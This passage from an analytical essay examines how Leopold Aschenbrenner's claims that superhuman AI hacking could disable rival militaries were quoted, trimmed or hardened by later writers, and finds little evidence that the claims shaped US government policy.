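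| Writer | What hacking would do | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | "Shut down" armed forces that lack superintelligence | "If", "plausible", "perhaps" |
| Mitre | Stop the victim from hacking back | "Might" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Destroy a state's critical infrastructure but not its nuclear deterrent | "Could" |
| Amadori and colleagues | Disable "retaliatory capabilities" | "Potentially" |

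The footnotes in *The three main doctrines* make it easy to merge Aschenbrenner's claim about hacking with his claim about nuclear weapons. One footnote quotes him as expecting "superhuman hacking" but cuts the sentence off before he says that it could cripple "much of" an adversary's force. Another quotes his heading about nuclear deterrents, then skips to his conclusion that it would be "no contest". The omitted text includes "it seems likely" and all his methods for defeating those deterrents, which are sensors, drones and interceptors. Without that text, a reader has little reason to doubt that hacking would defeat the nuclear weapons.

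Amadori and colleagues keep some of Aschenbrenner's caution. They quote his sentence calling a decisive lead of months "plausible", and they present the doctrine as other people's belief and call it a hypothesis. But their version of the doctrine is firmer than his. They say that once AI does the research, any gap "could only grow", so even a small lead becomes impossible to close. This doesn't follow from Aschenbrenner's numbers, since the gap could stop growing once the rival's own intelligence explosion began.

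Others were more careful to separate hacking from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a cyberweapon that would "suddenly and comprehensively" destroy a country's infrastructure but leave nuclear deterrence intact. That effect is more sweeping than crippling much of an army, but the targets are different. Rendall and colleagues accurately cite Aschenbrenner for the worry about submarines, launchers and missile defense. None of these writers adds evidence that the hacking would work, so the idea is no better supported for being repeated in several papers.

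### What reached governments

In November 2024, five months after the series appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman treat the recommendation as a sign that Aschenbrenner's side of the debate was gaining influence in American politics. They do not trace it to him, though the timing and the Manhattan Project comparison might suggest his influence. They name Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as advocates of the same general view, that democracies should stay ahead. Both companies had far more access to officials than Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee.

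A recommendation to Congress does not commit the government to a policy, and at the end of 2024 Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea of racing to superintelligence had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. Most politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

Mitre had presented a version of the hacking idea to the Senate by March 2025, and The Washington Times (2025) reported his "wonder weapon" to a wider public. He described the idea as the product of RAND's own work, and his version differs from Aschenbrenner's in what the attack would disable. Both versions could come from older writing about AI and cyberwar, or RAND's staff could have read Aschenbrenner's series, as many people in Washington did.

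Similar language is even weaker evidence of influence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, urges the "Free World" to win the AGI race, and Aschenbrenner's chapter on China is titled *The Free World Must Prevail*, but the phrase was common throughout the Cold War. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, could describe a race for exports as well as one for military power. Showing that the hacking claim had changed a government's plans would require a budget, an order or a memo that relied on it, and none of these writers cites one.
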